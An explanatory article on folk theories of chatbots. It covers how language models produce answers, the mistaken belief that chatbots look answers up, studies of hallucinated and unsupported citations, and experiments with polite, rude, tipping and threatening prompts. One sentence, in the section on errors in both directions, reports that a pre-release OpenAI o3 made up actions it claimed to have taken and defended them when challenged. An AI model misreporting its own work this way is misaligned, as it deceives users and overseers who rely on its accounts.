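# Folk theories of how chatbots work and the safety practices users invent

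## What folk theories are and how a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language. The most widely used ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models. Few users have studied how these models work, and people form their own explanations. Some think the chatbot looks up its answers, some that it gives better answers to polite users, and some that it keeps a file on everyone who talks to it. These beliefs lead users to say please, ask "are you sure?", leave out their real names, or open a new chat when a conversation goes badly. They often do these things for safety, to avoid getting a false answer or having a secret leaked.

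Researchers call such an explanation a folk theory, an informal account of how a system works that people use to decide how to act towards it. Experts hold folk theories too. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes the manner of explaining, not the speaker's education. Lin's examples include "stochastic parrots", a phrase that began as shorthand for a broad critique of the scale, data sources and harms of language models. It became a folk theory when people repeated it as a complete description of the models.

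A mental model is narrower than a folk theory. It is one person's working picture of a system's parts and what they do. Researchers often elicit it through interviews, or by asking people to draw the system or lay it out on cards. Somebody's mental model of a chatbot might include a search engine, a database and a censor, all connected, while the folk theory "it just googles things" includes no parts. A safety ritual is a practice, sometimes an effective one, that a user repeats in the belief that it protects them.

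### Thermostats and viruses

*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) is the classic study of a wrong theory that serves its owner well. Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about how they kept warm, twelve of them at length about their thermostats, and found two theories in use. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold the chosen level, and the furnace always runs at the same rate. In the valve theory, the dial sets how much heat flows, much as a gas pedal sets how fast a car goes. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but right, and the valve theory wrong. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, though the figure rests on small samples. In one sample of 43 college students, between 24% and 46%, depending on the preceding questions, would turn the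 dial past the temperature they wanted in order to heat a cold house faster.

The valve theory leads people to good decisions surprisingly often. People who hold it turn the heat up when the weather gets colder. A perfect thermostat would make this unnecessary, but in many houses the outlying rooms do cool down. They also set the dial high for a while when they come in from the cold. The furnace burns no harder, but the extra heat does make them feel warm sooner, because clothes, skin and walls are still cold when the air reaches its normal temperature. The theory also predicts correctly, though for the wrong reason, that lower settings use less fuel. Some people who hold the more accurate feedback theory get this wrong. One woman's husband argued that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, since the furnace would have to make up the difference in the morning. Kempton worried that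 converting everyone to the feedback theory might waste more energy than it saved.

People who hold the valve theory adjust the dial needlessly and sometimes forget to turn it back down. To improve their understanding, they have to give up the theory entirely, whereas people who hold the feedback theory only have to add a few facts about heat loss. Kempton's main informant, Bill, arrived at a partial feedback theory under questioning but had dropped it by the time the two spoke seven months later.

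Bill's case also shows that behaviour alone does not reveal a belief. He believed that a high setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes held back because it struck him as sinful, and so behaved exactly like a person with the other theory. Kempton's recordings of dial settings in New Jersey houses included one with almost hourly changes. He read these changes as a sign of the valve theory but conceded that a couple quarrelling over the temperature could have produced the same record.

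With computer security, the stakes are higher and the user gets less feedback. *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) identified eight folk models among home computer users, four about viruses and other malicious software and four about hackers. People used these models to choose security software, to decide which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring the rest. For example, someone who thinks of hackers as thieves after large sums would see little reason to protect a laptop with nothing valuable on it. According to Wash, botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, thrive because many owners' models give them no reason to take steps against botnets.

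In *A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Kauer, Günther and colleagues (2012) repeated Wash's study in Germany and sorted the answers into eleven models, eight of them similar to his. In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader (2015) surveyed a large representative sample of US internet users and found that those with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to say that they protected their computers. This finding complicates the idea that more knowledge means more safety. The survey relied on self-reports and does not show that stronger beliefs cause people to take more precautions. Still, a campaign that only weakened people's wrong beliefs might leave them doing less to protect their computers than before.

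### From news feeds to chatbots

Social media researchers began studying folk theories once platforms started using undisclosed rules to select which posts each person would see. *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 40 Facebook users, 25 of whom did not know that the site filtered their feed. Many had assumed that posts were missing because friends had chosen to exclude them. The researchers then showed participants the hidden posts next to the visible ones. Most ended up about as satisfied with Facebook as before, but they used it more actively and felt more in control. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* describes a related experiment with 40 users and records ten folk theories of the feed. Users who saw hints of the filter at work quickly developed theories and made plans based on them.

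Some of those plans look much like rituals. For *The algorithmic imaginary*, Bucher (2016) questioned 25 people who had tweeted about Facebook's algorithm. One, a student, posted late on weekday evenings but never on Fridays, and kept other people out of her profile pictures. A musician, whom Bucher calls Michael, announced an album on the night he thought best and used phrases such as "this is amazing!" The post brought 35 plays and no downloads. He kept his theory, but also suspected that Facebook favoured posts that people had paid to promote. A thermostat does not learn from its users, but Bucher points out that the feed algorithm does, so habits built on a theory of the algorithm become part of the data that shape it.

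DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 young users for *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* and found that 89% drew on what they had seen on the platform when forming their theories. Half combined this with outside sources, such as friends and magazines. One student, newly arrived from India, noticed that Instagram search results seemed to depend on hashtags, began using them, and got more attention from the intended audience. The theory was "good enough" for the student's purpose, whether or not hashtags really drove distribution. About 29% of the participants held their theories rigidly, and they tended to rely on their own observation.

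A good-enough theory can also stop working. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, imagines a closeted queer woman who tags her posts so that Facebook will not show them to her family. The tags work for a month, until the company changes something behind the scenes. Platforms give few signs of such changes, and companies update chatbots in the same way, so a user may keep relying on a protection that no longer works.

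Chatbots talk, which gives users a kind of evidence that a feed does not. People ordinarily judge other minds by talking with them, and In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes how readily they do the same with machines. In one experiment the article reports, participants made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one.

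The question of why some habits become rituals is older than chatbots. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who lived in the Trobriand Islands off New Guinea during the First World War, observed that the islanders used no magic when fishing the sheltered lagoon, where the catch was reliable, but had elaborate rites for fishing the open sea, which was dangerous and unpredictable. They were skilled sailors and did not confuse magic with seamanship. In *Magic, Science and Religion* (1925), Malinowski concluded that people turn to ritual when the outcome matters and skill cannot guarantee it.

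Both conditions often hold for chatbots. The same question can get a good answer on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday, for reasons the user cannot see, and the question may concern a medicine or a lawsuit. Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026) observe in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* that sociologists have so far contributed less to the study of chatbots than researchers in computer science or medicine. Among other ideas, they propose using power-dependence theory, which holds that people depend more on a source of help when they have fewer alternatives. They apply it to emotional dependence and do not discuss ritual. Combined with Malinowski's account, however, the theory suggests that we should expect the most elaborate rituals among people who use a chatbot in place of a doctor or friend they do not have.

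### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot is built around a language model, a trained network that takes text and returns probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The standard penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. After this stage, the weights hold a compressed and imperfect record of the text's patterns. The model can reproduce some passages word for word, although its weights contain no table of ready-made answers.

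After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on human raters' judgements of which replies are better, which shifts the model towards replies of that kind. This training alters the same weights that carry the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the common idea that the result is a neutral machine with a politeness filter on top. Some chatbots do have separate filters as well. In the official app of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, some of the political censorship is in the weights and some is in programs on the company's servers that interrupt or overwrite replies. A user who gets a refusal cannot tell which is responsible.

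After training, the weights stay fixed, so nothing a user types during a conversation changes them. Each message changes the context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes a reply. Suppose someone asks when the pharmacy near them closes. The product around the model combines the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new question. It may add a stored note about where the user lives and the text of a web page found by a search tool. The model uses all of this text to calculate probabilities for the first token of the reply. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. When the user sends another message, the new context includes the earlier exchange.

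A chatbot usually picks each token partly by chance. Suppose the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A setting called temperature makes these probabilities more or less uneven before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely token is chosen almost four times in five. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so it is chosen less than half the time. A different token early on can change the direction of the rest of the reply.

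The same process can be used to take actions as well as write text. If the product treats some of the model's output as commands, such as searching a database or sending an email, and feeds the results back into the context, the system becomes an agent. The model still generates each step by predicting the next token.

### Four distinctions

Lin argues that the common misconceptions about language models each contain some truth but are wrong because they treat different things as the same, and four distinctions can be used to separate these things.

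Some folk theories confuse the training objective with the deployed system. "It's just autocomplete" describes the first stage of training fairly well but covers little of how a finished product with tools works. On a set of genomics questions, a language model connected to biological databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Users make the opposite error when they see one chatbot search the web and assume that every chatbot does so for every answer.

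Each reply is one sample from the model's learned distribution of possible replies, so two different answers to the same question do not necessarily mean that the model has changed. If a user adds "please" and gets a better answer, the improvement may be due to chance rather than evidence for a folk theory that politeness helps.

Chatbot memory takes three forms. The model's weights retain some information from training. The context holds information that the model can use only while it remains there. Outside storage includes logs, profiles, and the memory feature that many products now have, which saves facts about a user and adds them to the context of later chats. The beliefs "it remembers everything about me" and "it remembers nothing" are both wrong, because opening a new chat clears the old conversation from the context but leaves outside storage unchanged. Companies may also use logs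 to train future models.

The last distinction is between competence at a task and agency. A model can write a consoling letter without wishing anybody well. Lin goes further and states that current systems have no unified beliefs or intentions and no conscious experience. Philosophers still argue about consciousness, but whatever the answer, skill at a task is poor evidence that a system has motives, and a user who tries to win its loyalty assumes that it does.

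### Three questions about a practice

Any protective habit raises three questions. Is the user's belief about the mechanism right? Does the practice change the model's behaviour as the user expects? Does it protect the user from the harm it is meant to prevent? The answers can differ. The householder who turned the dial to maximum was wrong about the furnace but still felt warm sooner.

They also call for different evidence. A belief about the mechanism has to fit what engineers know about the model and the product around it. Testing whether a practice changes the model's behaviour requires running the model many times with the practice and many times without it, and the result holds for that model, product and settings. Protection is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the person does with the reply. Lin cites a 2024 randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage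 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources. Doctors who had GPT-4 to help them scored only 2 points higher, a difference that chance could explain.

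## The belief that chatbots look up their answers

Many people believe that chatbots find existing answers rather than write new ones. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt. Of the respondents, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database, and 28% said it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

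Regular users did no better. In *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the published data, Punya Mishra of Arizona State University found that 27% of them chose word-guessing and 44% chose the database. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but fewer knew how they are trained. Only 39% said that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers write down rules and 23% thought people type in answers to millions of questions. That last belief fits the database view, since a chatbot that already had the answers would only need to find the right one.

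About half the respondents (51%) knew that AI systems can make things up. Mishra suspects that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database trust them too much. This is plausible, but the figures in the analysis do not show whether it is true.

The survey had no option for people who think chatbots search the web, so some of them may have chosen the database as the closest answer. The 45% therefore probably includes some people who had watched their chatbot run a search and described it fairly well. In a newer survey, from April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, could identify "LLM" as "large language model". That does not settle how many people believe chatbots look up their answers, because someone can know the term and still picture a database.

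### How people arrive at the theory

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed chatbots. The participants' folk theories covered how a chatbot works and where its knowledge comes from, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect of it. People built these theories by interpreting technical terms such as "machine learning", trying chatbots out, and comparing them to familiar objects. They used the theories to decide how to deal with the chatbot.

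Interviews by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, contain examples of all three. For CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, researchers interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news, and watched them use chatbots over a shared screen. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" of information stored by humans. Others thought chatbots collect data from "sources like Google and YouTube".

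Most interviewees had few technical terms for what a chatbot does, so they used words for what people do, such as "thinking" and "reading". Some meant these words as shorthand, but others assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and that its reply therefore matched them.

Well over half of the interviewees said they had received wrong information at least once, but the errors they noticed were often of a kind that a database would also produce. One person asked about college football and got last year's schedule. Another saw that every linked article dated from early 2024. Someone who thinks the chatbot uses a database can blame such errors on old records and keep the theory. These interviewees also kept using the chatbots, and often gently corrected a wrong answer and asked again.

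Search companies have also made the theory more plausible by putting AI-generated summaries on the results page. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Someone who types a question into a search engine has good reason to think the engine found the paragraph at the top of the page.

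### Programmers and the chatbot that could not browse

Programmers make the same assumption. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied them in two phases in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. The first phase began at a workshop in Copenhagen in November 2024, where about 45 software engineering researchers pooled what they had seen in their research and teaching. O'Brien and colleagues added findings from the literature and sorted the material into thirteen themes, eight about particular tools and five about language models in general.

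Several of the studies the team drew on found programmers who thought of chatbots as databases. In one study of students, the most common mental model was information retrieval, and many expected the chatbot to match keywords. In another study, programmers described ChatGPT as running Google searches, although the logs showed that web search was off. The team also offered anecdotes of its own. In one, a colleague believed that a chatbot could not hallucinate about an uploaded data file. In another anecdote, a chatbot told a user that a task would take several weeks, and the user came back weeks later to ask how it was going.

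In the second phase, the researchers looked for such beliefs in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million real conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This chatbot could not search the web, run code, open files or recall earlier chats, so anyone who asked it to do these things was mistaken or testing it. Two researchers read 500 randomly chosen conversations that contained Python code and excluded 92 that were not in English or not about Python. They flagged 78 of the rest and, with a third colleague, settled on 50 that plausibly showed a misconception.

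Web access was the most common category, with 20 cases. One user pasted a link to a data set of images and asked for a program that would detect fractures in them. The chatbot wrote one, although it had no way to check how the data were organised. In 14 conversations, users wanted the chatbot to catch errors that appear only when the program runs. Another seven conversations involved algebra. In four, users asked the chatbot to run code, and in four others they referred to an earlier chat as if the chatbot could still access it. No other category had more than three cases.

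These counts are rough. Three other members of the team labelled 29 of the conversations, and their agreement with the earlier labels was between 0.43 and 0.50 on a scale where 0.8 counts as strong, partly because they reserved the label for clear-cut cases. Some beliefs are also much easier to detect in logs than others. Pasting in a link shows that a person expects the chatbot to open it, but people who believe the chatbot looks up answers in a database type the same questions as people who don't.

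Sometimes the chatbot's replies gave users grounds for the mistake. When one user asked what "75% expentional" was, the chatbot wrote a short Python program with "Output: 2.117..." underneath. The number is correct (*e* to the power 0.75), but the chatbot had not run the program. The model had generated the output line in the same way as the rest of the text, and the user could not have known this from the screen.

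### What chatbots do when they search

The survey option that Mishra counts as correct, guessing the next words from learned patterns, fits a language model without tools. It leaves out that many current chatbots also search the web and add the pages they find to the context before the model writes its reply. The database option is still wrong when a chatbot searches, because there is no stored answer for it to copy.

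*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Overall, ChatGPT searched the web in only about 6% of exchanges and Claude in about 3%, although searches became more frequent over time on all four chatbots. Travel questions led to searches more often than health questions did.

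The researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. They then switched search off and reran the prompts that had led a model to search. Another language model graded the factual accuracy of the replies on a scale up to 5.

| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Accuracy with search | Accuracy on the same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
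| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Searching made three of the models more accurate and Claude slightly less accurate. The rows cover different prompts, so the scores can't be used to rank the models. The grader was also imprecise. Human raters came within one point of its scores only 67% to 77% of the time. The tests used the companies' developer interfaces, and the consumer apps may search more or less often.

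Models differ in how often they search the web, partly because of instructions that the user never sees. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched the web on 478 prompts instead of 634. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions written for o4-mini raised its count only from 140 to 169, so most of the difference lay in the models. A person who puts the same question to two chatbots may therefore get one reply based on web pages and another written without a search.

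### Errors in both directions

People who believe that chatbots look up their answers expect too much when a chatbot answers from memory. They take a precise date or figure as a sign that the chatbot has a record of it. They also expect the same question to get the same answer each time. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which students were alarmed to find that sending the same prompt again could produce a different program.

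The opposite slogan, "it's just autocomplete", leads people to expect too little. Someone who applies it to every chatbot may assume that a reply about this morning's news is invented, or that the links under it are fake, and so never open a page that would let them check. Amani and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of the cited addresses in the answers they examined were hallucinated.

It helps to know whether a chatbot searched for a particular answer, but asking it is a poor way to find out. Testers of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model found that it often made up actions it claimed to have taken and defended those claims when challenged. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want chatbots to display their abilities outside the conversation, with icons or a standard list of features, and to highlight common features they lack.

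Even when a chatbot does search the web, the search may not work as users suppose. One of CNTI's Indian interviewees chose Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels, and took its mix of sources for a neutral account. The search engines that chatbots use return some websites much more often than others. In the donated conversations, ten websites supplied 21% of all the results ChatGPT received and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were at the top for both, while Claude's search returned neither. Only one of the people CNTI interviewed, an American, wondered how much of an answer came from each source.

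### Asking for sources

If a chatbot copies its answers from somewhere, it should be able to say where, so many users ask for sources or feel reassured when links appear without their asking. Most of CNTI's interviewees treated the links as proof of accuracy. They looked over the site names but seldom opened the pages. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Others told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references, or to give "proof-based answers".

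Suppose someone asks a chatbot without search for a study on sleep and memory. The model generates a surname common in that field, then a likely year, a title made of the usual words, and a journal. Each part is probable given the parts before it, but no step checks that the whole matches a real publication. The citation may be to a paper that does not exist, or to a real paper but with the wrong authors, year or title. Telling the model to use only verified sources adds words to its context but does not give it a catalogue to check them against.

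*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which Walters and Wilder had two models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Many of these paired real researchers with made-up titles, so recognising an author's name doesn't show that a reference is real. Newer models still fabricate references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 benchmark in which 13 models had hallucination rates between 14% and 95%.

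Models do best with famous work, which appears often in their training text. *GhostCite* (2026) examined references that models wrote from memory and found that the ones that recurred most often were well-known papers. About 28% of the references dated 2000 were hallucinated, compared with almost 99% of those dated 2025. Real references were also more likely than invented ones to reappear when the researchers repeated the request. A reference that doesn't reappear is therefore suspect, though one that does may still be false.

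Experts also publish hallucinated citations. Another study cited in the *BibTeX* paper analysed 100 of them in 53 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning. Two thirds of the citations were completely fabricated. The researchers who wrote these papers presumably knew how a language model works, but they still didn't check the citations.

When a chatbot does retrieve a reference, the search engine returns a page with its address, both go into the context, and the model reproduces the address next to a claim. The page nearly always exists, but it may not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates references that don't exist from those that don't support their claims. A user who only checks that a link opens will catch only the first kind.

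*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them research 130 questions on the web and write reports with links. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the facts stated. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. The pages supported the facts less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

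Citations became less reliable when the researchers let two of the models use their tools more often. With a limit of two uses, the sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures fell to 17% and 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Two models are a small sample, but a user who asks for the most thorough report with the most links may get the least reliable citations.

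Their method is strict. A language model judged the claims and counted any it was uncertain about as unsupported. A link at the end of a passage also had to support every earlier sentence without its own link, including any that the model being tested had written from memory. This probably lowers the scores, although many readers would also take the link to cover the whole passage. Other benchmarks give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* quotes one that put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In another, built from tasks that people had given to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% on citation quality.

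Amani and colleagues started from the claims instead of the links and looked for a source for each one. The link directly after a claim supported it for 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the product. Some claims matched a page linked elsewhere in the reply. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% matched only pages that the search had returned but the chatbot had not cited, so the reader could not have found the evidence by clicking. At least 15% to 20% matched nothing the search had found. The model had probably produced these from memory, and they were the least accurate, with an average score of 2.84 against 3.47 for ChatGPT's claims with a supporting link. A reply with links at the bottom can therefore contain claims from three or four different origins, all written in the same confident tone.

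A study of chatbots' answers about the news, published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, a group of public broadcasters, found that 31% of answers had a significant problem with sourcing, the most common type of significant problem. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for every other assistant. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on news questions and found no significant relation between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 85% of its answers, and was right 94% of the time, while GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its answers and was right 85% of the time. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but among them, how often a model cited sources was a poor guide to its accuracy.

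CNTI's interviewees checked an answer when it contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would have serious consequences. They therefore miss a false answer when it fits their assumptions and the subject is minor. Their most common method was to ask a second chatbot, which may have been trained on the same text or found the same pages. A few opened the links and compared the pages with the reply. This takes longer, but it is the only one of these habits that would reliably catch the failure Onweller and colleagues found most often, a working link to a relevant page that does not contain the fact.

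## Saying please, offering tips and making threats

Saying please takes almost no effort, and most people who use chatbots say they do it. Some are polite to everyone, out of habit or character. Others hope for better answers, or want to protect themselves in case a future AI remembers who was rude to it.

People's motives for being polite to chatbots can't be read from their prompts, so pollsters have asked them. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a December 2024 survey of 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom, run by Future, the publisher that owns TechRadar. About half used AI (51% of the Americans and 45% of the British). Among these users, 67% of the Americans and 71% of the British said they were polite to it. Of the polite Americans, 82% said they did it because it was nice, and 18% did it in case of an AI uprising. That 18% is about 12% of all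 the American AI users in the survey, or some 30 people.

The percentages for the two reasons add up to 100%, so Future apparently did not let people say they hoped for better answers. The British figure had risen by 11 points in three months, but the sample included only about 230 British AI users, so part of that rise may be chance.

The polling company Talker Research put similar questions to 2,000 Americans in June 2024, and 44% described themselves as polite to AI and automated services. When the polite group were asked why, 68% chose "it's just my way", and 29% said that everyone deserves manners, human or not. Of all respondents, 39% thought that our past behaviour towards AI would one day be taken into account somehow. So quite a few people may expect some kind of reckoning, but be polite for other reasons or not at all. These figures are a rough guide at best, because both polls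 are commercial and supplied material for news stories, and Talker Research recruited people who answer online surveys for small rewards.

Neither poll shows how many people expect politeness to improve the answers, but some people do. TechRadar's article on the survey quotes a vice-president of the company Botify, who claims, without naming a study, that polite prompts can improve AI performance "by up to 30%".

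### Where the advice to tip and threaten came from

Tips and threats began as programmers' tricks. After OpenAI opened ChatGPT's model to developers in March 2023, some found that it seemed to follow a long list of rules better when the list ended with a threat. Later, a demonstration spread online in which GPT-4 wrote a longer explanation after the user offered it a tip. People took the extra length as proof that tipping worked, although longer explanations are not always better.

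The best-known endorsement of threats came from Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder, who had returned to work on the company's Gemini models. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Sergey Brin’s Interview at All-In Live from Miami* (2025), an interviewer mentioned getting "sassy" with Gemini on 20 May 2025. Brin replied that all models, not just Google's, "tend to do better if you threaten them", for example with physical violence. He said people felt weird about this, so the AI community did not really talk about it. Brin made the remark casually and described no test, but he was in a position to know.

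OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* gives developers roughly the opposite advice. It recommends starting without all-caps text, bribes or tips, which it calls generally unnecessary, and warns that if old prompts still contain them, GPT-4.1 may pay attention to them "too strictly". This suggests that the programmers had noticed a real effect. A threat attached to a rule may well make a model follow that rule more closely. But most people who ask a chatbot about a medicine or a contract want a correct answer, and a threat gives the model no additional facts.

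### The Wharton tests

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, tested whether threatening a model or offering it a tip makes its answers more accurate. They gave five models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and 100 engineering questions with ten options each.

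The researchers asked every model each question 25 times in its plain form and 25 times with each of eight additions. Two additions were offers of a tip, one of a thousand dollars and the other of a trillion. Three were threats, one to punch the model, one to report it to HR and one to kick a puppy. Another was a statement that the question was very important to the user's career. The two longest were a forwarded email about shutting the model down if it failed, and a story in which the model desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment.

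None of the additions reliably improved accuracy. Testing eight additions on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt for each set of questions. Five were statistically significant on the science questions and ten on the engineering questions, while chance alone would produce about two. So the additions did sometimes change the results, but not always for the better. The email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions because they responded to the email instead of answering. The cancer story produced the clearest gain, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's engineering score by almost 10 percentage points. Meincke and colleagues treat this as a quirk of that model, since the story had no comparable effect on the other four.

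The effects on single questions varied much more than the averages. An addition to the prompt could raise accuracy on one question by up to 36 points and lower it on another by up to 35. Some of this variation is luck. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 trials with the same prompt will differ by 36 points or more about once in 65 comparisons, and the experiment allowed thousands of comparisons.

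Some of the swings are real, though. For *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the same team had asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the 198 science questions 100 times each, starting with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". The two openings did about equally well overall, although GPT-4o-mini did better with "please" on one of the team's three measures, and GPT-4o on none. Yet GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between the openings on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Gaps that large over 100 trials are not due to chance. A small change at the start of a prompt is evidently enough to change the model's answer on some questions, but nobody knows how to predict which ones.

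Removing an instruction that told the model how to format its answer had a more consistent effect. The share of questions the model got right in all 100 trials fell by 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o-mini.

### How a useless trick comes to look effective

Suppose a thousand people each ask a question that a model gets right 60% of the time. About 400 get a wrong answer, so they open a new chat and ask again with a threat, which in this example has no effect. About 240 now get the right answer, as they would have without the threat, but to each of them the threat appears to have worked. The 160 people who got another wrong answer have no trick to recommend, so other users mostly hear about the successes.

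The real swings also mislead people. If a threat does help on a user's question, the user could repeat the comparison ten times, get the same result each time, and still be wrong to expect any benefit on the next question.

Even a careful user could hardly check alone whether saying please, offering a tip or making a threat improves a chatbot's answers. By the usual statistical standards, telling 60% accuracy from 65% on a single question takes about 1,500 trials of each wording, and most users try each wording once. They also have no answer key, so they judge a reply by how good it looks, and a long, detailed reply can look good even when it is wrong.

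### Polite and rude versions of the same question

For a while, rudeness seemed to work better than courtesy. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) used ChatGPT to generate 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, history and science, then put them to GPT-4o in five tones. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The model had to reply with only a single letter. Its accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for the very polite versions to 84.8% for the very rude ones.

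The difference of four percentage points amounts to two questions out of 50. Dobariya and Kumar ran the test ten times and found the difference statistically significant, but every run used the same 50 questions. The result shows that the pattern was stable for those questions, but it is weak evidence about any others.

They have since published two larger studies. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, a second paper with the same main title, repeated the original test and added 570 questions from a standard benchmark that covers 57 subjects. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, again used 570 questions from that benchmark, but told the models to show their reasoning step by step. They also rewrote the polite and rude openings so that all were about the same length. GPT-4o took part in every test:

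| Test of GPT-4o | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, letter only (2025) | 80.8% | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| 50 questions, letter only (2026) | 82.2% | 80.4% | 82.6% |
| 570 questions, letter only (2026) | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| 570 questions, step by step (2026) | 88.47% | 87.84% | 88.16% |

The advantage of rudeness almost disappeared when the researchers repeated their own test, and it did not return when they used more questions. Whatever the tone, GPT-4o scored about seven points higher in the test that asked it to reason step by step than in the one that asked for only a letter. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the instruction to reason may not explain the whole gain. Still, a user who wants a better answer from a model like this would do more by asking it to work through the problem than by changing the tone.

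Tone affected other models more, and in different directions. In the letter-only test on 570 questions, Dobariya and Kumar also tried flattery and threats, including a threat to destroy the model. GPT-5-nano scored 82.4% on neutral questions and 71.2% with threats. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score from 70.9% to 60.5%. Contrary to Brin's rule, threats lowered the accuracy of three of the four models, and raised that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 1.3 points.

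Even this pattern did not hold in the step-by-step test, where the effect of a threat changed direction in three of the four models. GPT-4o and GPT-5-nano now did slightly better under threat than with a neutral opening, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that a prompt's tone may put a model into a different mode of reasoning, such as one that spends effort checking for policy violations. They call this speculative, and it would be hard to test from outside the companies that make the models.

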